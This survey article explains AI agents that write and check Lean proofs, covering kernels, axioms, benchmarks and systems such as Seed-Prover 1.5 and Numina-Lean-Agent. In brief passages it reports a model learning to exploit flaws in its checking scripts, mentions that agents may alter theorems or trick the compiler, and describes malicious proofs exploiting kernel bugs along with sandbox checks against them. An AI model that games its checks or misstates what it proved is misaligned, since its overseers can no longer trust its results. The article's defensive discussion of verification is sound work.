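# Agentic proof engineering: AI systems that formalize and verify on their own for hours or days

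## Proof assistants, one-shot provers and agents

A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and which mechanically checks that each proof establishes its theorem. Turning a human statement and its proof into such code is called formalization. For most of its history, formalization was slow work for specialists. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) lists landmark formalizations including the four colour theorem in 2005, the odd order theorem of group theory in 2012 and Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres in 2014.

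Language models entered the field around 2020, first proposing single proof steps and later writing whole proofs of competition problems. In 2025 and 2026 they started to work as agents that edit multiple files, run the proof assistant, look up lemmas, invent new ones, and continue for hours or days. This practice is called agentic proof engineering, and the use of AI to translate human mathematics into formal proofs is called autoformalization. Rothgang's August 2026 list of notable AI formalizations includes the Green–Tao theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions and another formalization of the odd order theorem. Most of these systems write for the proof assistant Lean, and some for Rocq (formerly Coq).

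### What Lean checks

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A theorem in it is a statement in code, for example that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  sorry
```

Here `m` and `n` are natural numbers, `hm` is the hypothesis that `m` is twice some number `a`, and `hn` is the hypothesis that `n` is twice some number `b`. The last colon separates the hypotheses from the conclusion, that `m + n` is twice some `c`. The proof belongs after `:= by`, where `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, so people can state fifty lemmas first and prove them later in any order.

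To replace the `sorry`, a user writes tactics, which are commands that transform the proof state. The proof state lists what the user may currently assume and what remains to prove. Tactics can be large programs with bugs, but their output is a proof term, a fully explicit expression in Lean's logic. A small core program, the kernel, checks this term. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a faulty tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. A proof term cites earlier lemmas by name instead of copying out their proofs, which, as *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains, makes a library of some 283,000 theorems feasible.

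Mathlib is the main community library of definitions and theorems for Lean. It passed two million lines of code in October 2025, as van Doorn announced in *2 million* (2025). By August 2026, Rothgang counted 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions (many of them generated automatically), 770 contributors, and 28 maintainers who decide what goes in. The library took about eight years to write, but the fastest program in the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, part of a public comparison of independent checkers, checked all of it in 63 seconds.

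Every proof rests on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three. Propositional extensionality makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The quotient axiom makes two related elements equal once they have been merged into one class. The axiom of choice supplies an element of any type that has at least one. Users can declare more axioms at their own risk. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual gives a two-line example that derives 2 = 5 from a false axiom. `sorry` also uses an axiom of this kind, named `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. This check is important because the editor's tick mark for a finished proof appears even when a lemma further down still contains a `sorry`.

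A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem holds can now skip its proof. If the kernel accepts the proof and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, the conclusion follows from the hypotheses, even if the proof is long, inelegant and machine-written. A human still has to check the statement and the definitions it uses. For this reason, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, which they say takes far less time than learning to write proofs. In a large project, it can be hard even to identify which definitions to read. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that starts from the main theorems, follows their dependencies and keeps only the project definitions whose meaning could affect the result, plus any axioms. The tool treats Mathlib as trusted.

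Readers can safely skip a proof only under certain conditions. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Lean code can run arbitrary programs while Lean builds it, and such a program could change the meaning of notation or add a theorem that the kernel hasn't checked. For these cases the manual recommends comparator, a tool that starts from a trusted file containing the theorem's statement without its proof. It builds the candidate proof in a sandbox, then confirms outside the sandbox that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file, that the kernel accepts the proof and that the proof uses no unapproved axioms. A stricter setting checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

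Extra kernels can catch a proof that exploits a bug in the main one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a release note of 28 July, reports the repair of a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any theorem, even when comparator was used. Nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have that bug but had a different one, since fixed. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. Someone writing a proof in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, so the episode matters for proofs whose author might look for one.

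### From a theorem to a project

Most benchmarks for AI provers consist of isolated theorems, and the prover must find a proof of each that the kernel accepts. A formalization project involves a large body of connected code. Rothgang describes one that formalized a generalization of Carleson's theorem, a famously hard result on the convergence of Fourier series. Its 28 contributors, many of them undergraduates or specialists in other fields, produced 35,000 to 40,000 lines of new Lean. The code is in a repository, a shared folder with a full history of changes, and all the files must keep compiling together.

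Such projects usually work from a blueprint, a written plan that breaks the main theorem into definitions and lemmas and records which of them each proof uses. The dependency graph shows these links as a picture. In *LeanArchitect*, Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026) describe the usual order of work. Mathematicians write a detailed exposition, Lean experts translate each statement into code and leave the proofs as `sorry`, and then people fill in the gaps while the graph's nodes change from blue (unproved) to green. This lets someone prove a lemma without understanding the whole. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) gives the example of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, where the mathematician Terence Tao and collaborators used a blueprint to divide lemmas among many contributors, including non-experts. According to Rothgang,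 that project took three weeks.

The dependency graph can also expose mistakes. Zhu and colleagues' software reads the dependencies directly from the Lean code, and Tao used it to notice that an AI-generated proof of one lemma used none of the surrounding lemmas. The lemma's statement was valid Lean but did not express the intended claim.

Much of the labour comes from missing definitions. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, a slide deck from Meta, points out that stating a theorem about compact metric spaces first requires metrics, topology, compactness and the lemmas that connect them. Mathlib has all of these, but it is strong in algebra and full of gaps in differential geometry. When Zhu and colleagues wrote their paper, Mathlib had Taylor's theorem only for functions of one variable. Filling a gap with a new definition carries a risk that proving a lemma does not, because the kernel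 can reject a bad proof but cannot detect that a well-formed definition describes the wrong thing.

Provers do much worse on theorems from real projects than on isolated theorems. *From Chatbot to Proof Agent* (Stoskopf, 2026) compares results on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, and RLMEval, a set of 613 theorems from six real blueprint projects. Provers from about the same time reached 99% on miniF2F but 10.3% on RLMEval, even with 128 attempts per RLMEval theorem.

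### Search, sampling and loops

The three main ways to get a proof from a language model differ in when the model receives the proof checker's output.

In step-by-step tree search, the model proposes several next steps for the current proof state. The checker discards the illegal ones, and the search continues from the new states that the legal steps produce. GPT-f, the 2020 system with which Stoskopf starts this history, kept its open states in a queue and always expanded the one the model had given the highest cumulative probability.

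A one-shot prover writes the whole proof in a single output and does not see the checker's reply. Its makers compensate by sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Such scores are called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts per problem. Goedel-Prover, a one-shot model from 2025, solved 57.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, and its score was still rising slowly at 25,600. The rise is slow because p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies from problem to problem. If half the problems in a benchmark have p = 1/2 and the other half have p = 1/10,000, ten attempts solve practically all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half, for a score of about 50%. Reaching 60% takes about 2,200 attempts.

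The remaining method is an agent loop, in which the model acts, reads the result and decides what to do next. This section first considers how much the checker's reply helps.

Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each of them right half the time. A one-shot attempt succeeds only if all ten are right, which happens once in 2^10 = 1,024 tries on average. Making 1,024 attempts gives only a 63% chance of success, and a 95% chance takes about 3,070. If the checker instead checks each step separately and the model retries until that step is right, each step takes two tries on average, and the whole proof takes about 20. Each one-shot try writes ten steps, while each stepwise try writes one, so the model writes an average of 10,240 steps with the first method and 20 with the second. The gap is smaller for better models, but it remains. In Stoskopf's version, which has 50 steps at 95%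 reliability, a single pass succeeds 7.7% of the time, while checking each step separately takes about 53 tries on average to complete the proof.

This arithmetic assumes that someone has already found the ten steps. The checker can test whether a step achieves its goal only if that goal has been stated. Otherwise, it can confirm that a move is legal but not that it leads toward a proof. If every step offers two legal moves, and one leads to a dead end that becomes apparent only at the end of the proof, the search again faces 1,024 paths, and checking along the way doesn't reduce that number. The figure of 20 applies to a proof whose intermediate lemmas are known, true and together sufficient, like those a good blueprint supplies.

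Zhu and colleagues ran into the difference when they formalized the missing multivariate Taylor theorem. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro drafted a proof and a Lean blueprint whose lemmas all ended in `sorry`, and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, tried to prove them. After some revision of the plan, all but three nodes were proved. No amount of sampling could finish the last three, because some of the lemmas were false as stated. The blueprint used the ordinary derivative for a function that was differentiable only on a closed interval, where the right notion is the derivative within the interval. Asking GPT-5 Pro to refine the plan did not reliably help, partly because Aristotle returned little beyond a list of unsolved nodes. People corrected the statements and proved the rest by hand.

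### One turn of the loop

An agent is a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software that gives the model tools, records what has happened in a memory, limits time and money, and stops the run. Stoskopf summarizes how they work together in a few lines of pseudocode. While the problem is open and budget remains, the model receives the goal, the current state and the memory, and chooses an action. The environment carries out the action and returns feedback, which the harness adds to the memory.

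Given the theorem about even numbers, a model might replace the `sorry` with this:

```lean
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, mul_distrib_add]⟩
```

The idea of the proof is right. The first two lines unpack the hypotheses, so that `m` is `2 * a` and `n` is `2 * b`. The third line uses `a + b` as the number `c` that the theorem requires, and is meant to show by rewriting that `m + n` equals `2 * (a + b)`. This step needs the distributive law, and `mul_distrib_add` is a plausible name for it, but no lemma has that name. When the harness runs Lean, Lean returns the error "Unknown identifier `mul_distrib_add`".

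A one-shot prover's attempt would end with this error, and its next sample would start from scratch. In the loop, the error message goes back to the model, which uses a search tool to look for a lemma about natural numbers of the form `a * (b + c) = a * b + a * c`. The tool returns `Nat.mul_add`. The same law is also called `Nat.left_distrib`, as Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Quantifiers and Equality* notes, so either name would have worked. The model changes the name, the harness runs Lean again, and no goals remain. A careful harness then prints the axioms, finds no `sorryAx` and stops. An experienced user would have unpacked the hypotheses and supplied `a + b` in the same way, but would have proved the remaining equation with `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic that needs no lemma name.

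Larger agents repeat the same cycle with more kinds of action. They split a goal into lemmas, open other files, build the whole project, write notes for later, or hand a lemma to another agent. A program or agent that divides up the work this way is called an orchestrator.

An agent can fail even when every error message from the checker is accurate. Stoskopf describes runs in which one false assumption survived every iteration, and others in which the agent switched back and forth between two versions of the same file. The Meta slides also describe agents that repeatedly try the same proof strategy (labeled "Frontal Assault") and agents that give up as soon as they find that the library lacks something. These failures come from how the agent responds over hundreds of error messages, which the kernel does not check.

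### Four measures of autonomy

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, defines an agentic workflow as one that preserves state across calls to models and tools and selects operations such as planning, search and repair. Either the model or a fixed program may select the operations. This definition distinguishes an agent from a one-shot prover but does not specify how autonomous the agent is. People tend to use "autonomy" for four different quantities that are better kept separate.

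One measure is how long the system works between human interventions. On its own this measure is weak. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that helped reach a silver-medal score on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, ran for up to three days on a problem. But it was running a tree search on statements that experts had translated into Lean for it, which is not comparable to a colleague working unsupervised for days.

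Human input per unit of work is a separate measure from the length of an unattended run. The unit may be a theorem or a thousand lines of code, and the input may be messages, corrections or hours of expert time, including preparation. If an expert spends a month on a detailed blueprint and then leaves an agent alone for a week, the agent has run unattended for a long time but has also had a great deal of help. Jiang and colleagues ask for evaluations to record human interventions alongside the model, the tools and the resources, because a success rate alone doesn't show them.

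Systems differ in how much freedom they have to choose subgoals. Those with the least fill in a `sorry` under a lemma that a person has stated. An agent with more freedom invents the lemmas itself. One with still more also writes the definitions and revises the statements, so it can change what the final theorem means.

Finally, an agent has permissions on the machine, which determine the files it may change, the commands it may run and whether it can reach the internet. Building a Lean file can execute arbitrary code, so an agent that is only allowed to write Lean files and have them compiled can in effect run programs, unless the build happens in a sandbox.

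A system can score high on one of these and low on another. Reports of long runs mostly give the first, often misleadingly, because a run can last much longer than any one agent works. Stoskopf describes an experiment by Baudart, Lelarge, Stérin and Viennot in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked in Rocq on the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, and proved ten. The run lasted 51.6 hours, with 17.7 hours of active computation. It used 141 subagents, which made 12,427 tool calls, or about 88 each. If the 17.7 hours are a total over all the subagents, the average one worked for seven and a half minutes. Such a run shows that a harness can keep a project going for two days, but it is poor evidence that a single agent can sustain a line of reasoning for that long.

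A third kind of length, the time horizon that the research organization METR publishes for AI models, causes more confusion. It is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon doesn't depend on how long the model itself takes, which could be twenty minutes or two days for an eight-hour task.

This bears on plans to make AI safe by checking its work, such as the proposal for guaranteed-safe AI. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a smaller-scale example, in which AI systems prove cryptographic code correct and the kernel checks the proofs so that no one has to trust the prover. If producing such proofs requires a system that works unsupervised for days, picks its own subgoals and runs commands on a real machine, the kernel's check covers only the finished proof, not whatever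 else the system did while producing it.

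## From one-shot provers to tool-using agents: Seed-Prover 1.5 and Numina-Lean-Agent

The provers of 2024 and most of 2025 have been superseded, but their scores explain why developers turned to agents. Chen, Chen and colleagues report in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) that AlphaProof, which used tree search, solved 56% of PutnamBench, a collection of about 660 past Putnam competition problems, using about 500 TPU-days per problem (a TPU is Google's AI chip). One-shot models used less compute but were much weaker. Goedel-Prover-V2, one of the best downloadable models, solved 86 of the 660 with 64 attempts at each. ByteDance's first prover, the subject of *Seed-Prover* (2025), proved 201 of 657 in its light setting and about half with 18 chip-days per problem.

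ByteDance trained its agent Seed-Prover 1.5 (December 2025) to use tools. Project Numina, which develops open-source AI for mathematics, built Numina-Lean-Agent (January 2026) without any training, by giving Lean tools to a general coding agent.

### Seed-Prover 1.5: training a model to use tools

The model in Seed-Prover 1.5 can call tools to submit a lemma to Lean and read the errors, search Mathlib for theorems close in meaning to a query, and run Python, for instance to test a guess on small numbers. When Lean accepts a lemma, the harness stores it so later lemmas can cite it. A run ends when Lean verifies the final theorem, or after 28 tool calls or 64,000 tokens (word fragments).

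The training signal is one number per run: +1 if Lean verifies a complete proof and −1 otherwise. The model earns nothing for a useful search or a proved lemma. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices in successful runs more likely. For each token a_t that the model wrote after the text s_t, which includes the tools' replies, the algorithm computes the ratio

r_t = π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t),

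where π_old and π_new are the model's probabilities for that token before and after the update. It also estimates an advantage A_t, which is positive if the run went better than expected and negative if it went worse. Training maximizes the average of

min(r_t A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A_t).

The clip function keeps the ratio near 1. Once a token in a successful run has become 1 + ε_high times as likely as before, raising its probability further does not increase the objective, so a single lucky proof cannot change the model much.

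The model learns little from such a signal on problems that it always or never solves, because every run gets the same reward. Chen and colleagues therefore first trained the model on examples of tool use, then dropped the problems that it already proved easily and those that it could not prove under any prompt. Over roughly a thousand steps of reinforcement learning, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average number of tool calls fell from 15 to 10, and the average run shrank from 28,000 tokens to 17,000, although the reward favoured short runs only through the cutoff. The model also adapted its use of search to the subject, making about ten searches per run on FATE-H, a set of graduate-level algebra problems that rely heavily on Mathlib, and one or two on Putnam problems.

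### Why lemmas are a good size of step

Chen and colleagues argue that tactic-by-tactic provers call Lean too often and whole-proof provers call it too rarely. Unlike a single tactic, a lemma has a stated goal that Lean can check, and the model can reason at length before writing it.

The advantage over whole proofs is mostly one of repetition. Suppose a proof has ten lemmas of 50 lines each, and the first version of every lemma is wrong. A model that resubmits the whole proof and repairs one lemma per round writes 500 lines eleven times, or 5,500 lines. A model that submits lemmas separately writes each one twice, for 1,000 lines. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, this can decide whether the run finishes. (A coding agent gets much the same saving by editing a file in place.)

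ByteDance's results do not isolate this effect, because Seed-Prover 1.5 also differs from its predecessors in other ways. Better evidence comes from LongCat-Flash-Prover, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Meituan that follows the same route. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the model in three modes with a budget of 32 attempts per problem, counting tool calls against the budget. On PutnamBench it scored 4.9% when it wrote whole proofs without feedback and 10.4% when it could revise them using Lean's errors. When it first wrote a sketch, with the main proof complete but the lemmas still ending in `sorry`, and then proved the lemmas separately, it scored 28.9%, a larger gain than feedback alone produced.

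LongCat-Flash-Prover has 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active at a time. Meituan trained it to translate problems into Lean, write proof sketches and prove theorems. The model generated its own training data. It first tried each problem without tools. If every attempt failed, it used Lean's feedback to revise the one with the fewest errors, and if that failed too, it wrote a sketch. Checking tools discarded the failures, and the model trained on the rest before repeating the cycle.

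Meituan then trained the model by reinforcement learning with tools, but long runs made the training unstable. Meituan generates runs with one piece of software and updates the model with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The algorithm therefore ignores any run in which the geometric mean of their ratio over all tokens is too far from 1. In the remaining runs, it ignores individual tokens whose ratio is too far from 1. Meituan also had to repair its checking scripts after the model learned to exploit flaws in them. Specialization slightly weakened the prover's general reasoning, and it scored a little below Meituan's earlier general model on most of eight tests.

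### What Seed-Prover 1.5 achieved, and at what cost

On its own, the trained agent solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems. It had eight independent tries at each problem. If it ran out of budget during a try, it could summarize what it had learned and start again, for up to eight runs per try. The full system adds one model that writes a proof in ordinary language and another that turns the proof into a Lean sketch. The agent then tries to prove or disprove each lemma in the sketch. If it disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch. If it can do neither, the system breaks the lemma down in the same way.

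The sketch model needed a different reward because Lean can confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem, but not that they are true or easier to prove than the theorem. A sketch earned +1 only if it had at least three lemmas, Lean accepted its structure, the ordinary-language prover judged none of the lemmas false, and a language model scored its quality at 0.7 or more.

With all three models, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 of the 660 problems (88%), 80 of 100 on FATE-H, and 33 of 100 on FATE-X, which is at the level of doctoral exams or beyond. Its compute budget was 10 H20-days per problem (an H20-day is one day on an Nvidia H20 chip), or up to 18 years of chip time for all 660 problems. It solved most problems in the first few hours, but some took up to 53 hours. Chen and colleagues judged the 15 Erdős problems it solved (open-ended questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős) to be relatively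 simple mathematically.

Those scores are no longer the highest. By August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 problems in the current version of PutnamBench, averaging about six hours and $74 per problem. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes a much smaller open-weight model, also trained by reinforcement learning, that solved 587 for about $4 each. Mistral AI estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5 cost $300 or more per problem.

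### Numina-Lean-Agent: Lean tools for a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a command-line program that can split a request into sub-tasks, read documents, modify files and run tools, as Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* explains. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, connected it to Lean through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to call outside software. Claude decides when to use each of four tools:

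- Lean-LSP-MCP gives Claude what a person sees in a Lean editor, including a file's outline, the goal at a given line and the error messages. It can also compile a snippet on its own, try several tactics at the same point, and search the project or Mathlib.
- LeanDex takes a question in ordinary language and finds matching theorems and definitions in Mathlib and other packages. An older search tool, Loogle, is strict about the form of a query.
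- The Informal Prover uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro in two roles. One writes a proof in ordinary language and the other criticizes it, for up to 20 rounds. A proof passes only if three separate checks all find it correct.
- The Discussion Partner lets Claude ask another model for ideas when it gets stuck.

With Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model and internet search turned off, the agent proved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Adding the Informal Prover raised the number of problems solved from four to eleven. Claude wrote the Lean and Gemini supplied much of the mathematics, so the credit belongs to the combination of models.

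### The twelfth problem

The remaining problem, which Seed-Prover 1.5 never solved, was A5. A permutation of the numbers 1 to n rises or falls at each step, and the task is to find which patterns of rises and falls occur most often. The answer is the alternating patterns. For n = 4, five permutations rise, fall and rise again, while only one, 1234, rises throughout. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), a person can sketch the proof in a couple of paragraphs, but the company's AxiomProver system needed 2,054 lines of Lean and 518 minutes.

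Numina's agent repeatedly got stuck on the key lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that the model had lost focus because its context, the text it was working from, had grown too long. In the successful run, a subagent worked on that lemma alone, starting from a hint by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The problem took 34 hours and cost about $1,000. B6 took 13 hours and cost about $300, and the other ten each took between half an hour and five hours and cost roughly $50. These times are for a single process, since the agent worked strictly in sequence.

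It is less clear how much of this the agent did on its own. When Liu announced the result in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (2026), a Lean forum thread, Joseph Myers asked whether people had chosen the budgets and the subagent before the run, or only after watching earlier attempts fail. Myers wrote that the second case would look much more like a collaboration between people and AI. Liu replied that the team had calculated the budgets afterwards and that the agent had decided on its own to move the lemma into a new file. Yet the paper describes the subagent as a strategy the team adopted after several failed experiments. Both may be true, if the team's prompts allowed for subagents and the agent chose when to use one. But the 34 hours don't account for whatever people learned from the failures.

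*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) later solved all twelve problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model without extra training as a prover, in a harness that plans and stores lemmas. Neither the same model nor Goedel-Prover-V2 solved any of them in 128 one-shot attempts per problem.

| System | Solved | Slowest solved problem | Sum of solving times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-shot | 0 of 12 | – | – |
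| Goedel-Prover-V2, one-shot | 0 of 12 | – | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 of 12 | B1, 9 hours | 36 hours |
| AxiomProver | 12 of 12 | A5, 8.6 hours | 45 hours |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 of 12 | A5, 34 hours | 65 hours |
| LEAP | 12 of 12 | A5, 2 hours | 14 hours |

The times are a poor measure of efficiency because the systems used different models, hardware and amounts of parallel work. But they show that a perfect score did not require spending a day and a half on any one problem.

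### Formalizing a new paper with its author

Numina's other test was closer to research. Weikun He, a mathematician on the Numina team, had co-written a November 2025 preprint on effective Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, which bound the integral of a product of functions by the sizes of the individual functions. Together with a Lean expert and the agent, he formalized the preprint's results in under two weeks of intermittent work. They produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean, and the agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own.

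When Claude Code tried to prove the final theorem directly, it often chose a poor formulation and reached dead ends. The team therefore had it work from a blueprint that it could revise as it went. The agent tries to prove the planned lemmas in Lean. If an error shows that a step is wrong, vague or too large, the agent changes the plan by strengthening an assumption, restating a lemma or inserting a new one. In the Taylor's theorem project, people had to make such corrections.

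In one case the agent noticed that a lemma failed in dimension zero and added the hypothesis that made it true. This is fairly safe for a helper lemma, since any proof that uses the lemma must establish the new hypothesis. The same edit to the main theorem would weaken the result.

Liu called the project an example of high autonomy and said the agent wrote over 90% of the code. But the two experts wrote hints and edited the blueprint throughout, which a line count does not measure. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) accordingly lists the project under work with greater human involvement. At one point the agent failed completely on a conversion between real numbers and non-negative real numbers, a step that a paper would not mention. It succeeded after the team changed the workflow to handle such conversions in advance.

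### A trained habit or a borrowed skill

Both systems can work on a theorem for more than a day. Seed-Prover 1.5's 53-hour searches consist of many short agent runs, each limited to 28 tool calls. The model chooses its lemmas and tools within a run, and a fixed program decides when to retry, break a lemma down or start over. Numina-Lean-Agent leaves far more to Claude, which decides what to read, which files to create, when to ask for help and whether to change the plan. The agent also has wider permissions, since it edits files on a real machine.

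General software skill seems to explain much of Claude Code's success. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of formalizing advanced mathematics, found that 39% of Claude Code's tool calls were ordinary reading, searching and editing of files. On 18 of the 20 problems that Claude Code solved and a simpler loop did not, both followed the same mathematical plan, but the simpler loop stopped with one or two gaps left. Claude Code kept editing, and its finished work was typically more than three times as long. The difference on those 18 problems was therefore persistence rather than mathematical insight, though the comparison leaves out any problems that only the simpler loop may have solved.

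The skill also transfers to Rocq. Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026), in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, produced the ten Putnam proofs mentioned earlier by giving Claude a different set of tools. A specialist trained on Lean would probably need new training. Some specialists also use feedback poorly. Kung and colleagues tested Goedel-Prover-V2 on 30 olympiad-style problems. It solved three with 128 separate one-shot attempts at each problem, and two with one attempt and up to 20 revisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from six with one-shot attempts to eleven with revisions. Seed-Prover 1.5 shows that a specialist can learn to use feedback, but it has to be trained to do so.

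Specially trained models also have advantages. Leanstral 1.5 is cheap, and anyone can run it or LongCat-Flash-Prover on their own hardware. Numina published its code, but its agent depends on closed models from three companies. The Lean developer Patrick Massot asked in the forum thread what "open source" meant in that case.

The scores do not show which route is better. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Prover*, put DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general open-weight model, in a simple Lean harness and solved 39.7% of PutnamBench with eight attempts per problem. LongCat-Flash-Prover solved 28.9% with 32. But each of the eight attempts allowed up to 30 interactions, while LongCat's 32 included its tool calls. With a budget of 118 and an added tree search, LongCat reached 41.5%. Rute (2026) wrote on the Lean forum that such mismatches arise because some researchers count only independent runs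 of an agent, while others multiply that number by the thousands of model calls inside each run.

The two routes have since begun to merge. Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 partly in an ordinary file system with a command line, so that it would learn to work as a software developer as well as a prover. One of its proofs, about the running time of a data structure, took 2.7 million tokens and required the model to condense its working context 22 times. Zhu, Li and colleagues trained smaller models on about 36,000 successful runs by DeepSeek's general model. *AIProver* (2026) instead has Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex plan the work and delegate the Lean to a version of Leanstral with further training. On 509 hard training problems, that prover produced 205 faithful formalizations and another 173 that compiled but stated the wrong theorem, so the instructions leave the coding agent to judge whether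 the statement is right.

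## What the loop adds: a minimal agent and the search for Erdős proofs

Seed-Prover 1.5 and Numina-Lean-Agent differ from one-shot provers, and from each other, in model, tools, memory and budget all at once, so we can't tell from their scores which difference matters most. Several studies from 2026 vary these factors more deliberately.

### A minimal agent, built up part by part

Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built AxProverBase, a deliberately small harness for proving one theorem at a time. A general language model, the proposer, can first search Mathlib and the web in one batch. It then writes a proof, and Lean compiles it. If the proof contains a gap, marked `sorry`, the harness returns the goal that remains there, so the proposer can leave a gap on purpose to see what it has to prove. Once a proof compiles without gaps or extra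 axioms, a second model checks that the proposer hasn't altered the theorem or tricked the compiler. After a failure, a memory module gives the proposer information about earlier attempts, and it tries again, up to 50 times in the main tests.

Requena and colleagues measured what each part contributes by starting with the bare model and adding the parts one at a time. They used Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems.

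With one-shot sampling, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each proved only around 5% of the problems, even with 20 attempts per problem, and extra samples helped only on the easier ones. Showing the model its previous attempt and Lean's errors produced the largest gain of any addition. The gain shrank with more iterations, partly because a model that sees only its last attempt tends to repeat older mistakes.

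Memory produced the second-largest gain, and search tools the smallest. One version of memory gave the model its last five attempts in full. Another let it keep short notes, which it revised after every failure. With notes instead of full attempts, the agent proved 7% more theorems on average at 20% lower cost, and its results varied half as much between runs.

Memory and search seem to have helped by reducing the attempts lost to wrong names and syntax errors in Lean, which left more for the proof itself. Requena and colleagues classified each failed attempt by its first error. The full system produced 53% fewer wrong names and 26% fewer syntax errors than the version with feedback alone, but nearly the same number of attempts failed on an unproved goal.

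Web search added little, so finding solutions to old Putnam problems online can't explain most of the improvement. Solutions memorized in training can't explain it either, because they were equally available to the one-shot model. But the experiment added search to an agent that already kept notes, and search might add more to one that doesn't.

All four models had scored about the same on their own, but inside the loop the Claude models proved roughly three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Much of the gap came from attempts to import library files that Lean couldn't find. This was the first error in 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed attempts and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with about 1% or less for the Claude models. Raising Claude Opus 4.5's limit from 10,000 to 32,000 reasoning tokens per attempt helped as much as doubling the number of iterations, and cost less.

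With the higher limit, Requena and colleagues ran the agent once on each problem in five benchmarks. FATE-M is the easiest of the three FATE sets. LeanCat covers category theory, the study of mathematical structures through the maps between them.

| Benchmark | AxProverBase, one run | Seed-Prover 1.5 | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 or more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 54.7% | 87.9% | 13.0% |
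| FATE-M | 98.0% | – | 48.7% |
| FATE-H | 66.0% | 80.0% | 2.0% |
| FATE-X | 24.0% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LeanCat | 59.0% | – | 5.0% |

Without the harness, the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, had previously scored 8.25% on LeanCat with one attempt and 12% with four. The average cost across the benchmarks was $12.60 per problem, including failures. Hilbert, a more elaborate system that repeatedly splits theorems into subgoals, scored about the same on PutnamBench (55.9%) with a limit of 1.9 billion tokens per problem, compared with 4.2 million for AxProverBase. Hilbert is older than Claude Opus 4.5, so the better model probably accounts for some of that difference.

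A score of 54.7% is now well behind the leaders. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists four systems besides Aleph with reported solutions to all 672 PutnamBench problems by the end of September 2026.

How an agent organizes its context can matter even when feedback is equally available. *OpenProver* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) compares two designs on 185 theorems from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, with the same budget of 100,000 tokens per problem. In one, the model worked in a single long conversation and could call Lean any number of times. In the other, a planner kept a short "whiteboard" and gave tasks to workers that couldn't see each other's reasoning, while separate verifiers criticized the results. With the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, the single conversation solved 36.8% of the theorems and the planner design solved 57.3%. With Leanstral, they solved 21.1% and 28.1%,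 respectively. The designs differ in memory, division of labour and criticism, so the experiment can't show which of these produced the gain.

### Searching for proofs nobody has

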